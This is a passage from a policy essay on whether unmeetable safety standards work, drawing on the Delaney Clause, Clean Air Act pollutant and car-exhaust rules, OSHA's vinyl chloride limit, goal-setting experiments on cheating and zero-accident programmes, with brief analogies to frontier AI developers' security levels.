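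The number of pollutants regulated is easier to compare. The agency regulated seven in 20 years under the strict wording and limited emissions of most of the 189 within about 15 years under the new wording. But Congress changed more than the level of strictness. It also took over listing the pollutants, set a schedule for whole industries, and let the agency regulate all of a plant's hazardous emissions together. Graham had blamed the old law's failure partly on the listing process, and with the same vague duty to list pollutants, the agency might have moved slowly even under mild limits.

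### Cancer-causing additives in food

Representative James Delaney of New York had the Delaney Clause added to a 1958 law on food additives. The clause forbids regulators to treat an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal." If an additive causes tumors in rats, regulators may not consider how large the risk is to people. In 1958 chemists could detect many residues only in parts per million. Later instruments could detect parts per billion or less, so the clause came to cover risks from residues that were undetectable in 1958.

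Officials and legislators made exceptions for decades. In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give animals carcinogenic drugs as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after tests on rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label. The FDA decided in 1982 that it could approve an additive containing a carcinogenic impurity if the additive as a whole did not cause cancer in tests, and an appeals court accepted this interpretation of the law. In 1985 the FDA declined to ban a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee because it considered the risk trivial.

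The agency then tried to apply the same reasoning to two dyes used in cosmetics and drugs, which were covered by a nearly identical clause. It estimated that one carried a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the risks were tiny but held that the law had no exception for them. The dyes illustrate how enforcing a strict rule against such small risks can divert attention from larger dangers.

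Partial enforcement of the Delaney Clause had arbitrary results for pesticides. The clause applied to residues that became concentrated in processed food, such as tomato paste, but not to residues on raw tomatoes, for which the EPA could weigh risks against benefits. The agency refused some new pesticides because they had caused tumors in animals, while older ones that it had approved before modern testing stayed on the market, including some that were more dangerous. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called this the Delaney paradox in a 1987 report and recommended that the EPA allow negligible risks in both raw and processed food. The agency adopted much of this advice in 1988 and said it would not apply the clause to risks below about one in a million.

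Individuals and organizations, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued over four pesticides that the EPA had allowed under the new policy. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the clause barred the pesticides however small the risk, and that only Congress could make exceptions. The EPA now faced the loss of dozens of pesticide uses, including some it considered safer than the likely substitutes. In 1995 it settled a related suit by agreeing to a timetable for deciding on those uses.

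Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act the following year without a dissenting vote. It took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and put raw and processed food under a single standard, "reasonable certainty" of no harm. For carcinogens, the EPA has generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of no more than about one in a million. The new standard was weaker than the old one for processed food but stricter for raw food, where the agency could previously accept larger risks if farmers benefited enough. Regulators also had to consider all of a person's exposures together and add an extra tenfold margin for children unless reliable data showed it was unnecessary.

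The law also ordered the agency to review all 9,721 existing residue limits within ten years. By 2006 it had decided on more than 99 percent of them, recommending that 3,200 be revoked and another 1,200 changed. The Delaney Clause had not led to changes on this scale in nearly four decades, which supports the case for a milder rule. But the review also had a deadline and fees from manufacturers to help pay for it, so, as with section 112, it is hard to separate the effect of the milder rule from that of the other changes.

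The case also suggests that the unmeetable rule was useful in bargaining. Food processors and pesticide makers had wanted relief from the Delaney Clause for years, and after *Les v. Reilly* they had much more to lose from waiting. They probably accepted a health-based standard for raw food partly because the alternative was literal enforcement. If Congress had adopted a negligible-risk exception in the 1970s, environmental groups would have had less to bargain with.

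### Whether strictness was the cause

Agencies can be slow for reasons unrelated to the strictness of a law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration works under a milder statute than section 112, because its limits for toxic substances must be feasible. Yet Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA*, found that the agency had completed only 24 health regulations for specific substances in its first 17 years. They also noted that no American health and safety agency had issued rules for more than three controversial chemicals in a single year.

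They blamed scarce staff, scientific uncertainty and industry's incentives. A drug company wants the FDA to decide quickly because it cannot sell a new drug without approval. A factory that already uses a chemical saves money every year that OSHA fails to regulate the chemical, so its owner has reason to withhold information and contest every finding. OSHA's management made matters worse. The agency had seven heads between 1971 and 1986, and for more than two of those years it had none.

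Enforcement was also weak for rules that were easy to follow. Soon after it began work, OSHA made thousands of existing standards binding, many of them previously voluntary, including rules on details such as the height of handrails. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986) describes how critics ridiculed a rule on portable toilets for cowboys, and how the agency removed or amended 928 of its requirements in 1978. Firms could easily comply with a handrail rule, but *Health and Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley, 1994) reports that inspectors visited a typical firm about as often as Halley's comet passes, which is roughly every 76 years. At that rate, if a rule cost a firm $10 a year to follow and each visit could bring only a single penalty, the penalty would have to be about $760 before complying saved the firm money.

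Budgets are a plausible explanation for OSHA, whose staff fell from 3,015 to 2,176 between 1980 and 1985, but they fit the EPA less well. The EPA's staff grew from about 11,000 in 1975 to about 15,300 in 1989, although much of the increase probably went to new work such as cleaning up toxic waste sites. Politics clearly mattered at times. The EPA listed no new hazardous pollutants and issued no limits under section 112 while Anne Gorsuch led it from 1981 to 1983. Graham replies that the program also stalled under her predecessors and successors, who came from both parties and differed in their commitment to the environment. The Carter administration, which environmentalists had expected to act, issued no final limits either.

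Litigation is harder to separate from strictness because strict rules attract lawsuits. By Mendeloff's account, industry had sued over every major OSHA health rule except the 1977 limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. That rule cut permitted exposure by 90 percent but was less strict than was technically possible. This is only one case, and a milder limit might have drawn suits from unions instead. Mendeloff thought such suits would not fully offset the drop in industry suits, because unions and environmental groups had less money for lawyers.

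A comparison within the EPA avoids some of these difficulties. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act required the agency to limit pollution from new factories based on the best technology that had been shown to work, taking cost into account. Between 1970 and 1990 the agency issued such limits for several dozen kinds of factory. The same administrators ran this program and the section 112 program, under the same presidents, so general hostility to regulation cannot explain why section 112 moved more slowly. However, controls are usually cheaper to build into a new factory than to add to an old one, and the science on common pollutants was more settled. Strictness still seems to have caused some of the delay under section 112, though the records do not show how much.

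### What a strict law does when officials will not act

Giovinazzo argues that Congress deliberately demanded the impossible. By 1977 scientists had told legislators that most air pollutants have no safe threshold. A House committee nevertheless called the safe threshold "a necessary myth" that allowed officials to set standards at all, and Congress kept the wording. Giovinazzo compares this to Ulysses tying himself to the mast, because Congress expected companies to plead cost and uncertainty whenever the agency tried to act and ruled out those excuses in advance. Once the agency had accepted its duty to act, courts gave it some room to be practical about the details.

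His main example is the set of national standards for common pollutants such as ozone, which the agency must set without regard to cost. These rules partly fit the critics' account. States missed their deadlines in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, and in 2002 about 146 million Americans still lived in places that violated at least one standard. Yet despite the missed deadlines, total emissions of the main pollutants had fallen by nearly half since 1970, while the economy more than doubled. The national standards don't explain all of this decline, because Congress also set numerical limits for car exhaust.

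A strict law can also be useful to people outside government. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the EPA when it fails to perform a mandatory duty. The agency finished its limits on asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after the Environmental Defense Fund won a court order. Courts later ordered it to propose limits on arsenic and radioactive pollutants. Without these suits, the EPA might have set almost no limits under section 112.

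Citizen suits can also change the result in the model. The firm disobeyed the rule that cost 15 when officials enforced it half the time. If citizens have a 60 percent chance of winning the same penalty in cases that officials ignore, the total chance of enforcement rises to 80 percent, and the firm obeys again. Private suits also depend partly on chance, since citizens sue where they have money and evidence, and Graham complained that the suits took control of the EPA's priorities away from its staff.

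Citizen suits worked where the law gave the agency a definite task and a date. They could rarely force the agency to list a pollutant, because listing was a matter of judgment, and the delays built up at that stage. A milder law can also include deadlines and citizen suits, as the 1990 version of section 112 did. A strict law adds the threat of an outcome that the regulated companies would spend money to avoid, and *Les v. Reilly* shows that this threat can be quite effective if a court is willing to carry it out.

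In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 under the Delaney Clause. It had banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 because it caused tumors in male rats, but had continued to allow it in food. The agency acted after advocacy groups filed a petition in 2022. It said that the way the dye causes tumors in rats does not occur in humans, but that the clause required it to act anyway. Supporters of the clause can point out that it still gave citizens a way to make a reluctant agency act, and critics can point out that the agency did not believe the dye would cause cancer in people. Both arguments depend on citizens having some power to press for enforcement, which they often lack. For example, only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and European data-protection authorities have wide discretion over which complaints about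 chatbots to pursue.

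## Whether unreachable standards breed cynicism and cheating

Critics often say that safety standards nobody can meet breed cynicism, but this complaint covers three different reactions. People may stop taking the unreachable rule seriously, their disrespect may spread to rules they could easily follow, or they may pretend to comply and hide their failures. A company can react in one of these ways without the others. A firm that openly ignores a rule has no need to falsify its records, and a firm that falsifies its records may care a great deal about seeming to comply.

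### How inspectors lose cooperative firms

In *Going by the Book* (1982, reissued 2002), Bardach and Kagan describe how strict enforcement can turn a cooperative firm into a resisting one. They call a requirement unreasonable when obeying it at a particular site would bring little of the intended safety, or would cost far more than that safety is worth. They assume that most firms will follow sensible rules without threats, because accidents are expensive and managers care about their reputations, but that a minority will evade any rule they can. After a scandal, legislators tend to write rules with that minority in mind and tell inspectors to cite every violation they find.

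When an inspector cites a careful firm for something that endangers nobody and won't listen to its managers' reasons, they conclude that officials care more about violations than safety. They stop volunteering information, do only what the text of the rules requires and contest citations they would once have accepted. Trade associations and lawyers spread these tactics until an industry has what Bardach and Kagan call a culture of resistance. Inspectors then learn less from each visit and take the resistance as proof of bad faith. Bardach and Kagan would let skilled inspectors overlook minor breaches in exchange for prompt action on serious hazards, though the same discretion allows selective enforcement.

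Levin, in *Politics and Polarity*, gave a similar account of OSHA in 1979, drawing on his time as a Labor Department lawyer and as deputy director of President Carter's task force on workplace safety. Many inspectors cited every defect regardless of the employer's safety record, and they had reason to produce long lists of violations as evidence of good work. An employer who invested in safety before an inspection could not count on fewer citations. Levin thought it was a mistake to treat all employers like criminals, because OSHA had too few inspectors to succeed unless most employers complied voluntarily.

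Neither work offers a controlled comparison of similar firms under strict and flexible inspectors. Levin also traces much of the hostility to the long distrust between unions and employers, many of whom feared that workers would request inspections to gain ground in labor disputes. And employers resented rules that seemed pointless, such as OSHA's requirement for coat hooks on lavatory doors. A Level 5 security rule would not seem pointless to a manager who believed that foreign spies wanted the company's model weights.

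Whether a safety rule breeds cynicism may depend more on how it is written than on how much it demands. In *Safety regulation*, a review commissioned by the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Hale, Borys and Adams report that firms tend to follow the letter but not the spirit of rules imposed from outside. Small firms often wait for an inspector to tell them what to do instead of studying their own risks. The researchers mainly blame rules that prescribe specific measures, such as the height of the boards on a scaffold, because these leave a firm little to work out for itself. A rule that sets a goal leaves the firm responsible for finding a way to reach it, although the firm is then less sure whether it complies. If the researchers are right, a distant goal could cause less cynicism than a detailed rule that anyone can follow.

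### Whether disrespect spreads to other rules

Lawyers have long assumed that one bad law weakens respect for the rest. In *Flouting the Law* (2005), the American law professor Janice Nadler reported three experiments on this idea. She had searched the literature and found no earlier ones.

In Nadler's first experiment, 98 students read six newspaper stories, three of which concerned laws on property seizure, income tax and searches of rented homes. Some students read versions that stressed these laws' benefits, and others read versions that stressed their harms, which a separate group had rated as much less just. A different experimenter then asked all the students, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, how likely they were to commit eight common offenses, such as parking illegally or copying software. Students who had read about the unjust laws gave estimates 0.41 standard deviations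 higher, which is conventionally between a small and a medium effect. But Nadler gave no group neutral stories, so the difference may have arisen because the stories about just laws raised respect for the law. The students were also only predicting their own behavior.

Nadler next tested whether learning of an unjust legal outcome makes people more likely to disobey the law as jurors. She showed 228 students a television report about a young man who walked away while his friend attacked and then murdered a child. Some then read that the young man went to prison for a year, and others that he went unpunished. All of them then judged a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart and would spend his life in prison if convicted. The judge had told them to apply the law regardless of sympathy, so Nadler counted an acquittal as disobedience. The two groups acquitted at almost the same rate,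 43 percent of those who read that the young man went unpunished and 41 percent of those who read that he went to prison. Women seemed to react as she had predicted and men in the opposite way, which she could not fully explain.

She repeated the test online with 149 adults, and this time the results fit her prediction. The jurors acquitted in 39 percent of cases after reading about the unjust outcome, 16 percent after reading about the just one, and 24 percent after reading nothing about the young man. The difference between the three groups was statistically significant, but the gap between 39 and 24 percent was not significant by itself.

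These jurors broke the rules out of mercy and gained nothing by it, unlike a company that ignores a safety rule to save money. Nadler did not measure how long the effect lasted, and she acknowledged that a bad mood might explain it. In *Moral Spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler later came closer to observing self-interested misconduct, finding that people who had read about a verdict that offended their moral convictions were more likely to keep a borrowed pen than people whose convictions the verdict supported.

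People could follow all the laws in these experiments. The results would apply to an unmeetable standard only if the people bound by it saw it as unjust, which probably depends on what happens to those who fall short. A developer fined for missing Level 5 would have the grievance Fuller described, but one that had only adopted it as a goal would have little to resent.

### Claiming to have reached the goal

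In 1990, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting and concluded that people usually work harder toward specific, difficult goals than toward easy or vague ones. The benefit depends on people accepting the goal. In a 1984 experiment, Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon gave 140 Israeli technicians and engineers increasingly difficult targets. Performance rose with difficulty as long as people accepted the targets and fell once they rejected them. This is good evidence that a target can be too difficult to motivate people.

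Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether people who miss a target lie about it. They gave 154 American students seven one-minute rounds in which to make words from seven letters. They told one group to do its best and another to make at least nine words a round. A third group had the same nine-word target and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. Nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot study, so few students could expect to reach it regularly. Afterward the students checked their own words against a dictionary and reported the rounds in which they had made nine. Those in the third group also paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. The students believed that nobody could match their reports to their work, but the researchers could, because they had given each student a different set of letters in an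 extra round.

| Group | Students | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | Falsely claimed nine in rounds where they had made eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 15% |
| Target, no payment | 44 | 22.7% | 34% |
| Target with payment | 53 | 30.2% | 48% |

Most students were honest even when lying would have earned them money. Some false claims were probably careless counting, but students with a target overstated their results much more often than they understated them, while students told to do their best made both errors about equally often. The paid and unpaid groups did not differ significantly. The effect of the unpaid target is less certain than it appears in the table, because Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the gap between 10.5 and 22.7 percent would not be significant in a conventional two-sided test.

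The unpaid target resembles an aspiration, since students who missed it lost only the satisfaction of success. If the result holds, replacing a binding requirement with a stated goal would reduce the temptation to exaggerate but not remove it.

The students lied most when they had nearly succeeded. In the two target groups, those who lied in some rounds but not others had made an average of 7.5 words when they lied and 5 when they admitted missing the target. A small lie is easier to justify, and a narrow miss is more frustrating. By this logic, a developer that nearly meets Level 3, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly do, would be more tempted to falsely claim to meet the standard than one that is far from Level 5. A company facing a heavy fine would have a reason to lie however far it fell short, but outsiders are more likely to notice a large lie.

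The students who lied don't seem to have been cynics, since before the rounds began they were as committed to the target as the students who told the truth. *Motivated to disengage*, a later study, suggests that rewards are only part of the explanation and examines how commitment to a goal can lead people to set aside their moral standards. If commitment has this effect, managers who believe in a standard may be the ones who exaggerate how well their company meets it.

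In a 2010 word-game experiment by Bram Cadsby, Fei Song and Francis Tapon, participants who earned a bonus for hitting a target cheated more than those who earned a fixed amount per word or competed for a prize, and were no more productive. According to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, another study linked a series of high goals to mental exhaustion, weaker self-control and unethical behavior. That finding is directly relevant to standards that people miss year after year.

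In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued from such findings that management scholars had overstated the benefits of goals and ignored the harm. Locke and Latham replied that the critics relied on anecdotes and blamed goal setting for the effects of badly chosen goals. IZA World of Labor's *Goal setting and worker motivation* takes the middle position that goals work best in simple jobs with one measurable output and few chances to cheat. Guarding a model against theft is a complex job in which people have many chances to exaggerate their success.

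Schweitzer and colleagues expected less cheating where other people can see the results. Frontier developers still do much of the evaluation of their own security and models, as the students did when they checked their own work with dictionaries. A later section covers the reported pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments.

### Zero accidents

Construction companies have set workers an unreachable safety target for years. Many large British contractors display slogans such as "Target Zero" or "Mission Zero" on their site fences, although hardly anyone expects a big builder to go for decades without an injury. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, suggests that the programs may strengthen some workers' commitment to safety while others lose interest because they think the target is unattainable. Rawlinson and Farrell (2009), in *The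 vision of zero risk tolerance in craft workers and operatives*, interviewed six site workers who took risks and also concluded that the aim might be unrealistic. Six interviews are too few to estimate how many workers think this way.

Critics also fear that a zero target leads people to hide accidents. OHS Canada's opinion article *Moving away from zero* warns that managers may reclassify injuries and that workers may be afraid to report bad news. The oil company BP is a documented example of a related danger. Its declared goal was no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment, but in March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP's managers had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that the plant itself was safe. US government investigators found that workers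 had not felt encouraged to report problems, and that some feared retaliation. According to Construction Management's *Is it time to embrace ‘Safety Differently’?*, critics of zero harm say more generally that research has found no correlation between eliminating minor accidents and preventing fatal ones.

Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, used four years of official British accident data to compare large contractors with and without zero programs. They found that workers at firms with a program were slightly more likely to have a serious accident, but urged caution about the result. Neucom's *Zero harm safety management and safety differently*, a critical reply, notes that the firms came from the 20 largest by turnover, that the data contained four deaths and 214 major injuries, and that the researchers used company websites to decide which firms had a zero program.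 A slogan on a website is weak evidence of how a firm runs its sites.

The differences between the two groups of firms could be due to chance. If the slogan made no difference and both groups had done equal amounts of equally dangerous work, each would have about 107 of the 214 injuries on average. By a rough calculation, chance alone would still produce a split at least as uneven as 114 to 100 more than a third of the time, and would put all four deaths in the same group one time in eight. Firms with more dangerous projects may also be more eager to adopt a zero program. The study gives no support to the claim that zero targets save lives, but it is weak evidence that they lead to more deaths.

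Supporters of zero targets reply that the alternative is worse. Olatoye, Arewa and Husain (2024), in *Contemporary Safety Practices and Zero Fatalities Success Factors*, link deaths in British construction partly to a lack of ambition, and criticize the impression that accidents will always happen there. A manager who accepts two deaths a year as normal may stop looking for their causes. Some supporters also say that zero is a commitment to prevent every preventable accident, and that an injury does not always mean the firm has failed. Gerard Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed 27 European companies with such a commitment and found that managers and workers took it seriously. But the companies had chosen to join, and the survey had no comparison group.

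Sweden applies the same idea to roads. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. The policy assumes that drivers will make mistakes and gives road and vehicle designers the main responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. Engineers therefore put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, which cut deaths on those roads by roughly three quarters. Parliament set no date for reaching zero but adopted interim targets. Sweden missed the first, with 471 deaths in 2007 against a target of about 270. It then aimed for no more than 220 in 2020 and recorded 204, partly because of the pandemic.

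Swedish road deaths fell by almost 60 percent between 1997 and 2019 under a national goal of zero. British road deaths fell by about half over the same period without such a goal, so the goal can't explain the whole Swedish decline. But Swedish officials, who openly treated the goal as distant, still did practical work toward it and kept it after missing an interim target. Los Angeles promised in 2015 to end traffic deaths within ten years, but annual deaths rose from fewer than 200 that year to more than 300 in 2022. The city failed for many reasons, including slow work on dangerous streets, but by setting a deadline it turned a distant goal into a promise it clearly was not going to keep.

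### The height of the bar or the pretense

Drinking water rules suggest that people fake results more when a claim of compliance is at stake than when a target is high. The health goal for lead, like the one for arsenic, is zero, and no utility has a reason to falsify its tests to claim that it met that goal. Lead also has an action level of 15 parts per billion, which most utilities can meet and above which they must take costly steps. In 2015 Michigan officials left two high readings out of Flint's test results, on the ground that the samples did not qualify. This kept the city below the action level, which it would otherwise have narrowly exceeded.

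Honesty about a target does not solve every problem. The technicians in the Israeli experiment gave up on targets they found too hard, even though no one had to lie. A distant goal probably needs nearer steps that people believe they can take, as Sweden's had.

The experiments do not settle whether unreachable standards themselves cause cheating, because Schweitzer and colleagues did not tell their students that the target was out of reach. They called it "difficult, but realistic" and said that many earlier students had met it, so a student who admitted missing it was admitting to having done worse than others. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a target of 20 words that everyone knew to be impossible. If the students reported honestly and still tried hard, the pretense that the target was realistic would be the likelier cause of the cheating. If they reported honestly but stopped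 trying, calling the target impossible would have replaced cheating with a lack of effort.

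## Whether strict standards force safety to improve

A standard that nobody can meet today may still be worth keeping if it makes industry invent a way to meet it. Unlike the students in the word game, who could do little about their vocabularies, a company facing a limit it cannot yet meet can hire engineers, buy equipment or redesign its product. Economists call a requirement that relies on this response technology-forcing. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes it as a standard that existing technology cannot meet, which a regulator imposes so that producers bear costs they would otherwise leave to others.

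### How the pressure is meant to work

Buyers will pay for a faster car but gain little from cleaner exhaust, because most of the benefit goes to other people who breathe the air. Carmakers therefore had little reason to research pollution controls until governments required them. Rules that waited for working technology did not help much. In the early 1960s, California required exhaust controls only once someone had shown that they worked. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent developers, which triggered a requirement for 1966 cars. The carmakers had said they needed more time, but they quickly announced engine modifications of their own. According to an article from the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), they used none of the four devices, and many of the developers left the field because the process seemed too unreliable to justify investment.

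With a technology-forcing standard, the government first sets the required level, a deadline and a penalty, and industry then has to find a way to comply. Governments do this partly because they don't know what industry could achieve. Companies own the laboratories and the test data, and a company that admits it could do better can expect a stricter rule, so regulators who ask what is possible are likely to get a pessimistic answer. A deadline with a penalty gives companies a reason to find out how much they can improve.

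Thomas McGarity, the law professor who studied OSHA's slow rulemaking with Shapiro, defended this approach in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (1994). If a rule instead requires the best available technology, a company complies once it installs what already exists. Research into better controls may even hurt the company, since they can become the next requirement. A rule based on the harm, and backed by a threat to stop the activity, keeps up the pressure until the harm is gone. Defenders of this approach accept that some activities may have to end because nobody finds a safe way to do them.

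A variant of the compliance inequality describes when research pays for the company:

cost of research < gain in the chance of success × chance that the government imposes the penalty × penalty

Suppose a research program costs $100 million and raises a carmaker's chance of meeting a standard on time from 10 to 60 percent. If the government enforces the standard, missing it will cost the company $1 billion. The program is worth funding as long as the company thinks the chance of enforcement is more than 20 percent. If the standard is physically impossible to meet, research can't raise the chance of success, so no penalty makes it worthwhile.

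The chance of a penalty also depends on competitors. A government will hesitate to shut down every carmaker at once, so a company that expects all its rivals to fail has little reason to fear a penalty. If one rival succeeds, the government can punish the others because people can still buy cars.

### Vinyl chloride in the workplace

The vinyl chloride that the EPA struggled to regulate as an air pollutant also endangered the workers who turned it into PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that no more than 20 to 30 Americans get each year. At the time, OSHA allowed workers to breathe air containing up to 500 parts per million of vinyl chloride. In April it issued an emergency limit of 50. Days later, a study sponsored by the industry's trade association found the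 same cancer in mice at 50 parts per million. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours, which was about the lowest level it thought anyone could reliably measure.

Companies said the limit would shut them down. A representative of Hooker Chemical testified in July 1974 that its technical experts firmly believed the plants could not operate under it, and predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy website that collects failed industry warnings. A study for the plastics industry estimated that a complete shutdown would eliminate around two million jobs. Minutes of a *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974) list "not feasible" among the objections that one company, Air Products, planned to submit. The same minutes record an average exposure of 25 parts per million at one firm, far above the limit.

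OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell, partly agreed with the companies. It thought that vinyl chloride makers could reach an average of 2 to 5 parts per million and PVC makers 10 to 15, and that going lower was uncertain or infeasible. It estimated that the price of vinyl chloride would rise about 4 percent if its makers stopped at 2 to 5 parts per million, and about 72 percent if they went down to the lowest detectable level. But Snell gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and companies, so although it was independent, it still relied on what the companies knew and chose to tell it.

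The agency conceded that plants would not reach 1 part per million for every job in the near future, but it expected them to get there eventually for most jobs, most of the time. It therefore required employers to cut exposure as far as feasible with engineering controls and better work practices, and to give workers respirators wherever that was not enough. Companies could comply even if those controls and practices alone did not reach the limit.

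The manufacturers sued, but in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the limit. The court noted that the industry had made similar predictions about the emergency limit of 50 parts per million and had then improved greatly within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 to 12–13 in a few months. The companies, the court wrote, "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities." It held that OSHA could require technology that did not yet exist. It added that companies could use respirators where technology fell short, and that those unable to comply for reasons beyond their control could ask OSHA to amend the standard. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) observed that the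 court had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could meet the limit, so the ruling is better evidence of what the law allowed than of what engineers could do.

The standard took effect in April 1975. For its first year, workers exposed to no more than 25 parts per million could choose whether to wear respirators. A trade magazine article, *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions*, described how producers were improving their plants before that option ended. Some mechanized the cleaning of reactors, which workers had done by climbing inside and chipping plastic off the walls. Goodrich developed a process for stripping leftover gas from the plastic and licensed it to other firms. Most of the industry seems to have met the limit within about eighteen months. Retrospective estimates put the cost at $228 million to $278 million, roughly a quarter of the $1 billion forecast when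 OSHA wrote the rule.

Some plants did not fully comply. A survey for NIOSH, the federal institute that researches workplace health, measured the air at three plants that made vinyl chloride and seven that made PVC from it. At two of the vinyl chloride plants, some laboratory technicians, operators and loaders were still breathing more than the limit of 1 part per million, and readings at one plant reached about 85. The industry's forecast of a shutdown was wrong, but OSHA's more modest forecast, that plants could meet the limit in most jobs most of the time, was close to what happened.

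The limit was also not the only pressure on these companies. Workers had died, and manufacturers faced lawsuits and bad publicity whatever OSHA did.

### Cutting car exhaust by 90 percent

The Clean Air Act of 1970 applied the method to a much larger industry. It required 90 percent cuts in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from the 1975 model year and in nitrogen oxides from 1976. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production after January 1, 1975, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. Carmakers risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold without federal approval, more than most new cars cost.

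Congress also provided what one senator called an escape hatch, which let the head of the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had made every effort in good faith, the technology was not available, the National Academy of Sciences had not found otherwise, and a suspension was essential to the public interest. Five companies applied in 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, refused them all.

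Ruckelshaus had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had met them over the 50,000 miles the law required. He adjusted the figures for differences in fuel, wear and maintenance, and concluded that the companies could probably comply in time. The National Academy of Sciences had found that the technology was not yet available, though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions.

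In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the agency. Judge Harold Leventhal held that the agency could rely on technology still under development, but had to show that its prediction was reliable before overriding actual tests. The agency had built its case on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car.

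Much of the opinion concerns which mistake would be worse. An EPA official had argued that refusing a suspension was the safer choice, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them, but could not tighten them again if it had relaxed them too soon. Leventhal replied that relaxing them late would punish the company that had made the most progress. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford equipped its factories to meet the limits and the government then relaxed them for everyone, Ford would be selling cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'. The court saw no remedy for this. A company that expects the government to relax the limits for its competitors therefore has good reason not to be the first to meet them.

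The agency had the power on paper to shut down the car industry, on which about one in seven American jobs depended, but Leventhal also wrote that it would undoubtedly never use that power. Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown seemed near. Still, the court reasoned that a narrow exception for real difficulty can make a rule firmer, since officials then have less reason to abandon the whole rule.

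In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension but imposed interim limits that cut permitted emissions of the two pollutants to about half the 1974 level, with still stricter limits for California. Carmakers put catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn pollutants into less harmful gases, on most of their 1975 cars. According to a 1975 entry in the Congressional Record, the converters achieved 83 percent of the final goal. An article on the Resilience website argues that histories of the converter often underrate California, whose willingness to press carmakers in the early 1970s brought the technology sooner.

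Congress postponed the final limits in 1974, and the EPA granted another year in 1975. That June, the White House announced that President Ford wanted Congress to keep the current limits until 1981 (*Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975). A White House summary (1975) gave two reasons: the converters might pose health risks, and keeping the current limits would improve fuel economy. Congress set a new schedule in 1977.

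| Pollutant | Limit from the 1970 law (grams per mile) | First model year required | Model year in which the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994, in stages |

Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit itself to 1.0 grams per mile, which took effect in 1981. Carmakers met it largely with a more advanced converter that treated all three pollutants at once. Congress did not return to 0.4 grams until 1990.

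The carmakers' forecasts were therefore only partly wrong. They were never forced to meet the original limits or shut down, so nobody knows what they would have achieved by 1975 if the government had held firm. But they cut emissions far faster than they had before 1970. Legal Planet's *Weakening vehicle standards ignores decades of successful innovation* (2018), a post on an environmental law blog, reports that patents on emission controls surged each time the government tightened the limits. Companies can also file patents for strategic reasons, but the converters installed in cars are further evidence that the limits led to innovation.

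In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) attribute the partial success to the EPA's credibility and competition among the companies. Carmakers invested in research because they believed the agency would enforce some standard, even if they doubted that it would shut down Detroit's carmakers. Each company also had to worry that a rival would win approval when it did not. By early 1973 the Japanese makers Honda and Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, had shown in EPA tests that their vehicles could meet the 1975 limits over 50,000 miles. Their cars were small and had different engines from Detroit's, but the results made it harder to call the limits impossible.

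The law also led companies to disclose information. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing not to share research on the controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the resulting lack of information and the hearings the EPA used to try to remedy it. A company that wanted a suspension of the limits had to present its test results in public. The agency also ordered eight other vehicle manufacturers and the makers of the control devices to hand over theirs. The device makers were useful witnesses because, unlike carmakers, they profited if the limits stood.

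### Airbags and a coalition for failure

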